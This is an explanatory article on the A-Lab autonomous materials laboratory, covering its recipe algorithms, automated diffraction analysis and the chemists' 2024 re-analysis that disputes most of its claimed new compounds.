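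The A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, not from GNoME, and the supplement gives a Materials Project entry number for each one. The two papers are easy to mistake for one project because they appeared together and share two DeepMind authors, Merchant and Cubuk. DeepMind also supplied a second database of computed energies, which the team used to cross-check the targets' stability. This was a useful precaution in case the Materials Project was missing competing phases. The A-Lab's results bear on GNoME only indirectly, in that both projects relied on DFT energies of ordered crystals at zero temperature.

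### Recipes from published procedures

Chemists usually make compounds like these by solid-state synthesis, in which they mix powders, called precursors, and heat them until they react. The choice of precursors matters a great deal, and chemists usually start with ones that worked for a similar compound. The A-Lab's software imitated this habit using 33,343 procedures extracted from 24,304 publications, and it proposed up to five recipes for each target.

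The supplement gives one worked example, for the target MgNi(PO₃)₄. The first recipe used the most common precursors for magnesium, nickel and phosphorus, which are MgO, NiO and NH₄H₂PO₄. For the second, a machine-learning model searched the 28,598 compounds in the collection for the one most similar to the target that had been made from different precursors. It selected BaMg₂(PO₄)₂, which chemists had made from BaCO₃, MgO and (NH₄)₂HPO₄. Another model replaced the BaCO₃ with NiO, which gave a recipe of MgO, NiO and (NH₄)₂HPO₄. The software then moved on to less similar compounds. All five recipes were close variations, each combining an oxide, carbonate or hydroxide of each metal with one of two ammonium phosphates.

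Another model predicted a temperature for each recipe. The team averaged the five predictions for each target and used that temperature for all five recipes, so that one furnace could heat them together. For MgNi(PO₃)₄, the temperature was 900 °C.

### Mixing, heating and measuring

The A-Lab has three stations, and robotic arms carry samples between them. At the first, a dispenser weighs the precursors into a plastic vial, and a high-speed mixer stirs them for nine minutes with ethanol and ten small zirconia balls. A robotic pipette moves the slurry to an alumina crucible, where it dries at 80 °C.

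At the second station, an arm loads the crucibles into one of four furnaces, which hold up to eight each. The furnace warms slowly to 300 °C, which gives phosphate precursors time to react before they evaporate. It then heats faster to the chosen temperature, holds it for four hours and cools. At the third station, a shaker grinds the product with an alumina ball. An arm tips the powder through a steel mesh onto a sample holder, flattens it with an acrylic disc and places it in an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan.

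People still loaded the precursors and crucibles, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with breakdowns. Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average fault rate of about 3.9% over 1.5 years and 2,455 samples. Most faults were mechanical, such as an arm failing to pick up an object. They lost about 0.5% of the samples to broken crucibles. The machinery was reliable by these figures, and the dispute was never about whether the A-Lab had mixed and heated real powders.

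### How ARROWS3 chose the next experiment

When the recipes from the literature failed, an algorithm called ARROWS3 (Autonomous Reaction Route Optimization with Solid-State Synthesis) chose what to try next. It relies on a reaction's driving force, the free energy the reaction would release per atom. Reactions with a large driving force tend to go faster. But the precursors rarely turn into the target in one step. Atoms move slowly in solids, so reactions usually begin where two grains touch, and two precursors may form an intermediate compound first. If that intermediate is very stable, little driving force remains for the step that forms the target, and the reaction stalls.

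In *Autonomous decision making for solid-state synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues (2023) tested the ARROWS3 algorithm on YBa₂Cu₃O₆.₅ (YBCO), a well-known superconductor. They first ran all 188 combinations of 47 precursor sets and four temperatures. Only ten gave YBCO with no detectable impurity. They then counted how many of the 188 results each search method needed to find all ten. ARROWS3 needed 87, while two general-purpose methods, Bayesian optimization and a genetic algorithm, needed 164 and 167 on average.

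ARROWS3 did better because it used the reactions seen in early experiments to choose later recipes. It recorded that BaO and CuO react at 800 °C to form BaCuO₂, which then reacts with Y₂O₃ to form Y₂BaCuO₅. Y₂BaCuO₅ did not react with any of the precursors within the four hours allowed. The algorithm therefore favoured precursor sets without those pairs, and soon found three more successful recipes. The general-purpose methods treated each precursor as an unrelated label, so a failure with one set was of little use in choosing the next. The comparison covers one well-studied compound, but it includes the failures that chemists seldom publish.

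In the A-Lab, ARROWS3 began by repeating a failed recipe at a temperature 300 °C lower, to identify which intermediates formed first. It then raised the temperature in steps of 100 °C. After each step it identified which pairs of phases had reacted and added them to a shared database, which grew to 88 pairwise reactions. For the next attempt it prioritized precursors that avoided the harmful pairs and left the largest driving force for the target. It calculated driving forces from Materials Project energies, with a correction for the entropy of atomic vibrations.

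The database also let the A-Lab skip many experiments. For the target CaTiNiP₂O₉, 18 precursor sets and four temperatures gave 72 possible experiments. The A-Lab had a record of Ca(OH)₂ turning into CaO below 700 °C, so sets containing Ca(OH)₂ would repeat those containing CaO. Removing these duplicates left 48 experiments. The A-Lab then found that every set led to one of two groups of intermediates. Neither group reacted further, so it abandoned the target without running most of the 48.

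All of this reasoning depended on identifying the phases in each sample correctly. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping peaks can make a mixture hard to interpret, and write that the algorithm then keeps running, but less efficiently.

### The synthesis of CaFe₂P₂O₉

The calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ is the A-Lab's best-documented example of this process. The four recipes from the literature all called for 1,100 °C. Three combined Fe₂O₃ and (NH₄)₂HPO₄ with CaCO₃, CaO or Ca(OH)₂ as the calcium source, and the fourth combined CaO, Fe₃O₄ and NH₄H₂PO₄. All four samples came out glassy and contained little of the target, probably because they had melted.

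The A-Lab repeated the recipes at 800 °C, and all four produced Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄. To form the target, these intermediates would have to react with the remaining iron oxide:

$$\mathrm{Ca_3(PO_4)_2 + 4\,FePO_4 + Fe_2O_3 \rightarrow 3\,CaFe_2P_2O_9}$$

This step has a driving force of only 8 meV/atom, based on the Materials Project's energies. ARROWS3 therefore proposed two new combinations, Fe₂O₃ with NH₄H₂PO₄ and Fe₃O₄ with (NH₄)₂HPO₄, each with CaO as the source of calcium. The A-Lab had tested neither pair, so the algorithm had no record of either forming FePO₄.

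The Fe₂O₃ mixture behaved like the first four. The Fe₃O₄ mixture gave new diffraction peaks at 800 °C that matched no phase in the Materials Project or the ICSD. At 900 °C the A-Lab identified a new intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, which can form the target by reacting with CaO:

$$\mathrm{2\,CaFe_3P_3O_{13} + CaO \rightarrow 3\,CaFe_2P_2O_9}$$

The driving force of this reaction is 77 meV/atom. The reactants in the two equations contain the same atoms, so the mixture on the successful route was 69 meV/atom less stable and had that much more energy to release in the final step. The A-Lab reported that a sample heated at 1,000 °C contained 75% of the target by weight, and it stopped there.

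The example shows how ARROWS3 was meant to work, although luck played a part. The algorithm tried the successful combination because it lacked data on one pair of precursors, and it had not predicted the helpful intermediate. It is also unclear why the route changed. The A-Lab's reaction table lists Fe₃O₄ turning into Fe₂O₃ in air at 600 °C or below, so the two new mixtures should have been similar, and the supplement does not explain the difference.

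There is independent evidence that the target exists. The supplement cites a 2023 report in which mineralogists described crocobelonite, a mineral with the same composition. The report came out after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper. One of the mineral's two forms has the same space group as the target. This makes the synthesis more plausible, but the 75% figure still depends on how the A-Lab's software analyzed the diffraction pattern.

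### Identifying phases with a neural network

The A-Lab identified its products with XRD-AutoAnalyzer, a neural network that compares a diffraction pattern with those of a fixed list of phases. Szymanski, Bartel and colleagues developed it on compounds of lithium, manganese, titanium, oxygen and fluorine, and described it in *A probabilistic deep learning approach to automate the interpretation of multi-phase diffraction* (2021). They trained the network on simulated patterns because large collections of labelled experimental ones are scarce.

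A simulated pattern is cleaner than a measured one, so the researchers distorted each simulated pattern as real samples do. They stretched or compressed the unit cell by up to 4%, which moves the peaks. They also broadened the peaks, as very small grains would, and changed their heights by up to 50%, as grains lying flat would. These distortions help the network recognize imperfect samples, but they also make it more tolerant of real differences in composition. By Vegard's law, a unit cell of table salt stretched by 4% is the same size as the cell of a solid solution in which potassium has replaced about a third of the sodium.

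The 2021 version dealt with solid solutions separately. The researchers took 43 pairs of compounds with similar structures and ions of similar size, and calculated patterns for three intermediate compositions of each pair. After removing duplicates, they added 115 hypothetical solid solutions to the 140 ordered phases on the list.

For the A-Lab, the team trained a separate network for each target. Each network's list of phases contained the computed target and the experimental structures in the ICSD that shared the target's elements, including carbonates and hydroxides. The team simulated 200 distorted patterns for each phase. The A-Lab article says that this followed the earlier method, but its description of the list does not mention hypothetical solid solutions. Such a network can identify only phases on its list, so if the true product is missing, the target may be the closest match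 available.

The software repeats each prediction 100 times with half of the connections in part of the network switched off at random. Its confidence score for a phase is the share of repeats that select that phase. The score measures how often one network gives the same answer, so it can be high even if the correct phase was never on the list.

For a mixture, the software identifies one phase, subtracts its peaks and analyses what remains. It follows each plausible choice as a separate branch and keeps the branch with the highest average confidence. The 2021 version stopped when everything left was below 5% of the original pattern's strongest peak, so it could overlook a minor phase. It was also poorly suited to detecting when a disordered sample had been matched to an ordered structure. If the ordered structure should produce a weak superlattice peak and the sample has none, subtraction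 leaves no extra peak to trigger another step.

### Correcting the predicted cell

Nobody had measured the diffraction patterns of most targets, so the team had to simulate them from the DFT structures. This introduced another error, because DFT with the PBE functional makes unit cells too large and so puts the peaks in the wrong places. Across 11,519 structures that the team compared with experiment, the calculated volume was too large by 4.32% on average.

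The team trained neural networks of four designs to predict the correction and averaged their results. On 1,152 structures set aside for testing, the average volume error fell from 4.02% to 1.78%. For a cell that expands equally in all directions, this reduces the error in the position of a peak near 30° from about 0.4° to about 0.2°.

The correction made it much easier to recognize a target, but the remaining error limits what can be concluded from the peak positions. A volume error of 1.78% is about 0.6% in the cell edge. The cubic cells of MgO and NiO have edges of 4.21 and 4.18 Å, which differ by only about 0.8%, so agreement between the predicted and measured cells could barely distinguish one composition from the other. A chemist can check the fitted cell of a known compound against a precise published value, but the A-Lab had no such value for most of its targets.

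### Automated refinement

A second machine-learning system carried out a Rietveld refinement to confirm the phases and measure their weight fractions. It used reinforcement learning, in which a software agent tries actions and adjusts its choices to earn more reward. The agent operated GSAS-II, a standard refinement program, and decided at each step which quantities to adjust or reset. It earned reward by lowering R_wp, which measures the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. It lost reward if the program crashed or if the agent took too many steps without improving the fit.

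According to the supplement, the team trained the agent on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. It tested the agent on three mixtures of Li₂CO₃ and MnO₂, and reported that the fitted weight fractions matched the expected 56% and 44%. Because the team already knew which phases were present, the test shows that the agent could estimate their proportions in a simple mixture, but not whether its fit would reveal that a phase had been misidentified. Detecting such errors mattered more for a claim to have made a new compound.

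The reward did not address that problem either. The agent was rewarded for improving the fit of the phases that the neural network had proposed. It could change the size of each unit cell by up to 10% before the software reset it, enough to stretch the cell of NaCl almost to the size of KCl's. It could also adjust the phase fractions, the grain size and the strain within the grains. The list of adjustable quantities does not include the share of each element on a site, so the agent could not convert an ordered model into a disordered one.

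When the agent's fit was poor, a person took over the refinement. If the team suspected disorder, it refined a version of the target in which some metals shared sites at random. The original article counted such a product as a success if it "retained the same crystal structure and overall composition" as the ordered target. It does not report how poor a fit had to be for a person to take over, or how many of the 41 successes involved this. The rule suits a study of whether a recipe gives roughly the intended material, but it is poorly suited to claiming that the material is new, since the disordered version may already be known.

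### The 50% rule

The A-Lab kept working on a target until a sample contained more than 50% of it by weight, or until no untried recipes remained. This threshold was practical because once a recipe gives mostly the right product, a chemist can usually improve the purity by grinding the powder more finely or heating it for longer. In the team's earlier work on ARROWS3, a recipe for one form of LiTiOPO₄ reached 54%, just above the same 50% goal. Szymanski and colleagues ended the search there, milled the same precursors before heating them, and obtained the compound with no detectable impurity.

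The A-Lab article describes no such follow-up for its 41 successes. A sample could therefore count as a success with almost half of its crystalline mass in other phases, and the percentage came from the automated fit. The supplement describes separately measuring the elements in only one product, which came from the failed attempt to make CaCr₂P₂O₉. For the successes, diffraction was the main evidence for both structure and composition.

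The A-Lab ran further experiments on a target when its software reported that a sample contained 50% or less of it. If the software misidentified the product and reported more than 50%, the lab stopped making samples that might have exposed the mistake.

### The reported results

The A-Lab tested 355 recipes in 17 days. Szymanski and colleagues reported that 130 of the recipes (37%) produced their targets, and that 41 of the 58 targets (71%) were made. The gap between the two percentages reflects how much the choice of precursors matters.

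Recipes based on published procedures produced 35 of the 41 compounds the A-Lab reported making, and they worked more often when the reference compound was very similar to the target. ARROWS3, the algorithm that learned from failed attempts, found better routes for nine targets. Six of these had given no product with the first recipes, and they make up the rest of the 41.

The team concluded that calculations could effectively identify new materials that chemists can make. The experiment was not designed to test this thoroughly, because the team attempted no clearly unstable compounds for comparison. DFT placed 50 of the 58 targets on the hull and the other eight less than 10 meV/atom above it. Among these targets, the team found no clear relation between computed stability and whether the synthesis succeeded.

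### Why 17 targets failed

Szymanski and colleagues sorted the failures by cause.

| Reported cause | Targets |
|---|---|
| Slow reactions | 11 |
| Errors in the computed energies | 3 |
| Evaporation of a precursor | 1 |
| Melting to a glass | 1 |
| Target predicted to be unstable | 1 |

The 11 slow reactions all included a step with a driving force of 50 meV/atom or less. Chemists normally heat such mixtures for longer or at a higher temperature, or regrind them partway through. The A-Lab could not yet plan these steps, so the team did the work by hand, heating six of the mixtures to higher temperatures and regrinding and reheating the other five. This gave two more compounds, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and Mg₃NiO₄, and raised the total to 43 of 58, or 74%.

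CaCr₂P₂O₉ failed because its ammonium phosphate precursor evaporated. The product had about 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom, compared with 0.66 in the starting mixture. Mo(PO₃)₅ melted and cooled to a glass. Ta₄PbO₁₁ was one of the eight targets above the hull, and more stable phases formed in its place.

The team blamed the remaining three failures on errors in DFT energies. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ gave LaMnO₃. Chemists have made LaMnO₃ many times, yet the Materials Project placed it 120 meV/atom above the hull. If its computed energy were low enough to match experience, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer look stable. A similar error in the energy of the common oxide Yb₂O₃ had probably made YbMoO₄ look stable, and the team suspected a related problem with BaGdCrFeO₆.

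The article also says that better calculations would have made a success rate of 78% possible. The team reached this figure without assuming any additional successes. They removed the three targets with suspect energies from the total, which left 43 successes out of 55.

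## December 2023 to March 2024: chemists re-examine the A-Lab's diffraction patterns

Within days of the A-Lab paper's publication on 29 November 2023, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted objections on X. The paper's supplement plots each measured diffraction pattern with the one calculated from the A-Lab's model of the sample. Palgrave thought many of the calculated patterns did not fit, and told VentureBeat that some models were "utterly, completely different" from the data. He also argued that some of the compounds were already known, and sent *Nature* a letter with examples. Peplow's *Robot chemist sparks row with claim it created new materials* (2023) covered the argument in the journal's news section.

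Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group behind the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December. He maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds in the paper, and offered further evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. He conceded that a person could refine the data better, but said the objective was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", not what a human could do outside it (Chemistry World, 2024).

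The new evidence addressed only part of Palgrave's objection, because a mixture of known compounds can also contain the right elements. Ceder's concession matters because the A-Lab's claims depended mainly on refinement, and a better refinement might overturn them.

Ceder's group also made a more modest claim in *Nature*'s news report, which Leeman and colleagues quote. The group said the A-Lab could quickly prove that a substance can be made, and human chemists could then improve the synthesis and study the material. A laboratory could be useful in this way without discovering anything, but it would still have to identify its products correctly.

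Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, saw Palgrave's posts and proposed analyzing the paper together. Their groups posted a preprint, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis*, in January 2024, and *PRX Energy* published the peer-reviewed version on 7 March. Both versions conclude that the A-Lab discovered no new materials.

### 36 successes, seven partial successes and four errors

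The analysis covers 43 compounds, two more than the A-Lab's headline figure of 41. According to Leeman and colleagues, the A-Lab classed 36 as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than 50% of the sample by weight. Two of the 36, Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, formed only after the team reground and reheated the samples by hand. The original 41 excludes those two and consists of 34 successes and seven partial successes. The A-Lab's 71% success rate therefore included seven targets that had not reached the laboratory's own goal.

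Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 successes. The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit to the diffraction pattern | 18 |
| Structure file differs from the predicted structure | 8 |
| No evidence that the elements are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

The counts add up to 53 because some compounds have more than one error. Twenty-one compounds have one error, ten have two and four have three. For 13 compounds, the only error is the lack of evidence for order. A known disordered compound could also explain the data for these 13, although Leeman and colleagues did not class the fits as very poor.

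Leeman and colleagues define the category of 24 as cases in which no evidence supports the predicted order and a known disordered version exists, but their detailed discussion shows that the second condition does not always hold. Mn₂VPO₇, for example, would combine the known compounds Mn₂P₂O₇ and Mn₂V₂O₇, and they found no report of such a mixture. They also cite no earlier versions of CaCo(PO₃)₄, CaMn(PO₃)₄ or CaNi(PO₃)₄. If the A-Lab made any of these four compounds, even a disordered product might be new.

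For those four, it is hard to show that both metals, or both phosphorus and vanadium, entered the same crystal. The calculated pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄, which contains no calcium. Measuring the average composition would not help if the calcium were in another phase or in glass, so a chemist would have to measure the composition of individual grains or refine the data much more carefully.

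### Poor fits and altered structures

The A-Lab relied on a poor fit when it reported making Ba₂ZrSnO₆, and the reaction had been largely unsuccessful. The target is a perovskite in which zirconium and tin occupy separate sites. The A-Lab's calculated pattern left several substantial peaks unexplained, but Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with four known phases. By weight, the sample was 44% BaSnO₃ and 21% BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, and the remaining third or so was unreacted SnO₂ and ZrO₂.

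Of these four phases, only BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ has the composition of the target. If the new fit is roughly right, the sample was well below the 50% threshold, even with the disordered version counted as the target. A correct analysis would have prompted the A-Lab to try other recipes.

Unexplained peaks can also show that an element is missing from the main product. The A-Lab's fit for K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ left out several peaks, all of which match Cr₂O₃. Leeman and colleagues fitted the pattern with Cr₂O₃ and K₂Ti₂(PO₄)₃, a known compound with no chromium. Titanium and chromium differ by only two electrons, so X-rays can hardly show how much chromium is in the phosphate. But the Cr₂O₃ peaks show that some of the chromium did not enter the intended compound.

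In eight cases, the structure file that the A-Lab team supplied described a different structure from the one it had set out to make. Szymanski and colleagues had disclosed that they refined disordered versions of some targets, but their paper still listed them as successful syntheses. Leeman and colleagues objected that the team had changed its predictions to match the data, and that most of the changed versions were already known.

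Some of the replacement models were also chemically doubtful. The predicted structure for NaCaMgFe(SiO₃)₄ was too ordered, but the file supplied to replace it mixes all four metals completely. In pyroxenes, the known minerals of this type, the metals mix only partly, with sodium and calcium sharing one site and magnesium and iron sharing another. Chemists have reported pyroxenes with many ratios of these four metals, and the A-Lab's pattern matches them well.

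### Mg₃NiO₄ and the missing peak

Mg₃NiO₄ is the clearest case of a target that did not form. The Materials Project predicted an ordered version of the rock-salt structure, with nickel at the corners of the cubic cell and magnesium at the centres of its faces. Planes with equal numbers of nickel and magnesium atoms then alternate, half a cell apart, with planes whose only metal is magnesium. The waves scattered by the two kinds of plane do not cancel completely, so this structure would produce a peak near 21.1°.

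If the metals are mixed at random, every plane has the same average contents and the waves cancel. Nickel has 16 more electrons than magnesium, so the peak from the ordered crystal should be easy to see. By a rough calculation, it would be more than a tenth as high as the strongest peak. The A-Lab's scan covered this angle but shows no such peak.

The structure file for this sample also has the metals mixed at random, in the space group of ordinary rock salt. Its cell edge is 4.2031 Å, between those of MgO and NiO. Leeman and colleagues used Vegard's law to estimate the composition. With edges of 4.2140 Å for MgO and 4.1718 Å for NiO, the share of nickel among the metal atoms is

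$$x_{\mathrm{Ni}} = \frac{4.2140-4.2031}{4.2140-4.1718} = \frac{0.0109}{0.0422} \approx 0.26$$

The recipe for Mg₃NiO₄ calls for nickel to make up a quarter of the metal atoms. The A-Lab had apparently dissolved all the nickel oxide in the magnesium oxide, producing a solid solution. Such solutions exist at every ratio of magnesium to nickel, and chemists have long studied them as catalysts.

Leeman and colleagues write that the cell edge corresponds "exactly" to Mg₃NiO₄, which overstates the method's precision. They also cite a published edge of 4.1889 Å for MgNiO₂, in which half the metal atoms are nickel, but the same formula gives 59% nickel for that compound. They also noticed that the marks for expected peak positions in the A-Lab's plot do not line up with the measured peaks, and they attribute this to a mistake in producing the image. The estimate of 26% is good evidence of a solid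 solution with roughly the intended composition, but the case against the ordered structure depends mainly on the missing peak.

The result is also chemically plausible. With three magnesium atoms to each nickel atom, mixing entropy lowers the free energy of the random crystal by about 24 meV/atom at 1,000 K. The extra regrinding and heating by hand helped the metals mix, but the entropy effect grows with temperature, so higher temperatures also favour the random arrangement over the ordered one. Leeman and colleagues claim only that ordered Mg₃NiO₄ would need a different synthesis, not that it is impossible to make.

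The A-Lab's rules still counted this sample as a success because it had the target's composition and underlying structure. Leeman and colleagues argue that order matters. In spinels, a large family of oxides, the distribution of metals over the sites affects magnetism and electrical conduction. In perovskites, it can affect catalytic and ferroelectric behaviour. Properties calculated for an ordered crystal may therefore be a poor guide to those of the actual sample. Counting the disordered crystal as the target would also mean that the target was not new.

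### Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ and the height of one peak

For Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, the evidence depends on a peak's height rather than its presence. Taguchi and colleagues reported a compound with this composition in 1995. It has the structure of the mineral murdochite, a variant of rock salt in which one metal position in eight is empty. Manganese has its own site, and magnesium and nickel share another at random. The predicted structure is the same except that magnesium and nickel also occupy separate sites.

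The compound should have a peak near 18.4° whether its magnesium and nickel are ordered or disordered. Leeman and colleagues calculated that this peak should be 33% as high as the strongest peak if the two metals are disordered, and 59% if they are ordered as predicted. The A-Lab's ordered model greatly overestimated the height of the measured peak, which suggests that the predicted order was absent.

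Impurities weaken this argument. MgO and NiO have strong peaks at the same angles as some of murdochite's, so either oxide could make the 18.4° peak look relatively weaker. If rock-salt oxides added 80% to the height of the strongest peak, the ordered compound's 18.4° peak would fall from 59% to 33% of that height, the value expected for the disordered compound alone. An analyst would have to fit the whole pattern, with the impurities included, to tell these possibilities apart.

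The sample probably contained impurities. The A-Lab's model almost completely missed a peak just above 30°, which matches a spinel such as NiMn₂O₄ and does not come from murdochite or rock salt. Leeman and colleagues suggest that the sample was a mixture of rock salt, spinel and murdochite, with the three metals spread among them. However, their published fit uses only a nickel manganese spinel and NiO, so it shows that known phases might explain the pattern but not that the sample contained disordered murdochite. Either way, the A-Lab's result is unreliable because its model omitted at least one phase that was probably present.

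### Lead-antimony pyrochlores and Naples yellow

Five of the 36 successes are pyrochlores, oxides with the general formula A₂B₂O₇ in which some of the oxygen may be missing. Lead occupies the A site in all five, and antimony and a second metal occupy the B site. They are closely related to Naples yellow, a pigment based on Pb₂Sb₂O₇. The ancient Egyptians used versions of this pigment, some containing tin, and people have lost and rediscovered it several times since.

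The A-Lab's formulas make the match with known pyrochlores hard to spot. Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, for example, is Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅ with every number doubled and the elements listed in a different order. Cascales and colleagues had reported pyrochlores for each of the five second metals in 1985 and 1986. They described antimony and the second metal as sharing the B site at random, whereas the Materials Project's versions placed the two elements on separate sites.

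The ordered models and the published disordered compounds have very similar cell sizes. Leeman and colleagues converted the ordered cells to an equivalent cubic edge to compare the two directly.

| Second metal | Atomic number (antimony is 51) | Edge in the ordered model (Å) | Published edge, disordered (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | 50 | 10.62 | 10.56 |
| Indium | 49 | 10.58 | 10.59 |
| Zirconium | 40 | 10.66 | 10.63 |
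| Hafnium | 72 | 10.64 | 10.61 |
| Iron | 26 | 10.49 | 10.48 |

The largest difference is 0.5%, for tin. The calculated patterns of the ordered and disordered tin compounds are also almost identical, because the extra peaks from ordering are very weak. Leeman and colleagues fitted the measured pattern with the known disordered compound and some unreacted SnO₂. They also fitted the other four patterns with known disordered pyrochlores, adding PbHfO₃ for the hafnium sample and In₂O₃ for the indium sample.

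They write that indium, tin and hafnium all scatter X-rays much as antimony does, so order would be very difficult to detect. Indium has only two fewer electrons than antimony and tin one fewer, but hafnium has 21 more, so the claim is wrong for hafnium. The intensity of a superlattice peak increases with the square of this difference, so the same ordering should produce peaks roughly 400 times as intense with hafnium as with tin. The hafnium peaks might still be small, because lead has 82 electrons and dominates the pattern. But a careful X-ray measurement might show whether the hafnium compound is ordered, and likewise the iron and zirconium compounds.

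Correcting the mistake does not support the A-Lab's claim, since Szymanski and colleagues presented no evidence of order in the hafnium compound. But the "very difficult to detect" explanation then applies to two of the five pyrochlores, and someone could test the other three further.

*Preparation and X-ray diffraction data for the new pyrochlores*, a paper from the 1980s, gives earlier evidence of disorder in related compounds containing magnesium, nickel, copper or zinc. It reports that a random arrangement gave the closest match to the peak intensities. Those four metals have at least 21 fewer electrons than antimony, so X-ray diffraction could distinguish them from it. Tin and indium have almost as many electrons as antimony, so a similar comparison would reveal little. Chemists have good reason to expect tin and antimony to mix, but the A-Lab's diffraction pattern can neither confirm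 this nor rule it out.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's diffraction patterns for different products were identical. She thought the A-Lab had made several variants of the same compound by substituting one element for another, and that its software had treated each new composition as a new compound. She still found the approach "very interesting" and worthy of publication in a leading journal.

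The A-Lab's neural network would have had trouble identifying the pyrochlores even if every relevant phase had been on its list. The ICSD has entries for disordered versions, but their diffraction patterns are almost identical to those of the ordered versions, so the network would have had little basis for choosing between them. Leeman and colleagues describe the wider problem as a positive testing strategy, in which an investigator looks only for evidence that confirms the hypothesis.

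### Absent order and unproven order

For some of the 24 compounds with no evidence of order, the data contradict the prediction, and for others the measurement could not have tested it. The table gives examples from the 43 compounds, including one of the partial successes.

| Target | What the predicted order would change | What the A-Lab's data show | Status of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mg₃NiO₄ | Adds a peak near 21.1° | No such peak | Absent |
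| Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ | Makes a peak at 17.9° very strong | No strong peak there | Absent |
| Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ | Raises the 18.4° peak from 33% to 59% | Peak much lower than in the ordered model | Probably absent |
| MgTi₂NiO₆ | Changes peak heights slightly | Known disordered compound fits well | Unproven |
| Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ | Adds very weak peaks | Known disordered compound fits well | Unproven |
| MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ | Adds a peak at 9.3° | Scan began at 10° | Unproven |

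The spinel Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ is the partial success. Nickel and antimony differ by 23 electrons, so whether they are ordered strongly affects the diffraction pattern. Gama and colleagues had reported the same composition in 2003 and found the two metals disordered. The A-Lab's data match the disordered version much better, and the structure file the A-Lab team supplied also has nickel and antimony mixed.

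MgTi₂NiO₆ is harder to judge. The known compound, Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃, has the structure of the mineral ilmenite, with magnesium and nickel sharing a site. In the predicted compound these two metals are ordered, which adds no new peaks and changes the heights of the existing ones only slightly. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data with the known compound and 2% NiO by weight. They accept that an exceptionally careful analysis of the peak heights might provide evidence of the ordered phase, but point out that Szymanski and colleagues had not offered such an analysis.

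MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, one of the A-Lab's targets, has the same composition as a known compound, Cu₁.₅Mg₀.₅V₂O₇, in which copper and magnesium are disordered. The predicted ordered version should have an extra diffraction peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. Remeasuring the sample over a slightly wider range would show whether the peak is there. The A-Lab's software had no instruction to look for the feature that distinguished its target from the known compound, so it did not extend the scan.

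When order is unproven but not ruled out, Leeman and colleagues prefer the known disordered compound. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what a paper has demonstrated, but it gives weaker grounds for saying what a particular crucible contained. They sometimes move from the first kind of claim to the second. They write that the data in at least 40 of the 43 cases "can" support the conclusion that the predicted material did not form, but they also assert that the A-Lab did not make the vast majority of its claimed compounds. The evidence for the first statement is considerably stronger than for the second.

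### The limits of the re-analysis

Leeman and colleagues did not have the A-Lab's original diffraction data, so they used software to read the patterns from the published plots. The software had trouble recognizing the green dots that marked the measured points. They instead digitized the calculated curve and the difference curve and added them to recover the measurement. Because the points on the two curves did not line up, they had to interpolate.

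Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that this gave data of lower quality than the original. They also lacked the instrument's settings and had to estimate the peak shapes from the patterns. These limitations are most likely to distort small differences in peak height, which matter for compounds such as MgTi₂NiO₆. A large unexplained peak, like the one in the Ba₂ZrSnO₆ pattern, is visible in the published plot without this processing. They present their fits as better than the A-Lab's but do not call them definitive.

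The chemists published new refinements for only 11 of the 43 compounds. For most of the others, they matched the pattern to known phases in the ICSD, which is a much weaker test than fitting it. They describe their matches for the 18 phosphates as preliminary and argue that the A-Lab team was responsible for proving its own claims. That argument is fair by the standards of scientific practice, but it leaves open what many of the products are.

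Some of the proposed matches do not account for every element. For Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, the two candidates are BaNaVO₄ and NaVO₃, neither of which contains tantalum. The same two are listed for Ba₆Na₂V₂Sb₂O₁₇, and neither contains antimony. Leeman and colleagues mention that the missing elements may be in phases they had not identified. In a separate study, Yamamoto and colleagues had made the tantalum compound and found a structure different from the predicted one. Their work suggests that a compound with this composition exists but that the Materials Project had the wrong arrangement of atoms.

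The layered compound KMn₃O₆ is similarly unresolved. The A-Lab's model missed several strong peaks. Leeman and colleagues found that the positions of the main peaks agree with K₀.₃MnO₂, which forms when potassium permanganate decomposes above 800 °C, and the A-Lab had heated its sample to 1,000 °C. But the peak heights do not match well, which Leeman and colleagues suggest may be due to flat grains, impurities or other layered phases. They do not settle on one product.

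These weaknesses affect the critique's alternative identifications more than its case against the original ones, because a chemist can see that a model doesn't fit a pattern without knowing which model would. Where the fits are poor, the critique's main claim is fairly secure, but its list of proposed products is provisional.

### How many targets the A-Lab made

Leeman and colleagues accept that three targets, CaFe₂P₂O₉, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, formed as predicted. They find only the diffraction pattern for CaFe₂P₂O₉ convincing. The fits for the other two are so poor that Leeman and colleagues accept these compounds largely because they were already known to exist. Three successes out of 58 targets is a rate of 5%, which they contrast with the A-Lab team's 78%. The 78% leaves out three targets, and the corresponding rate for all 58 was 74%.

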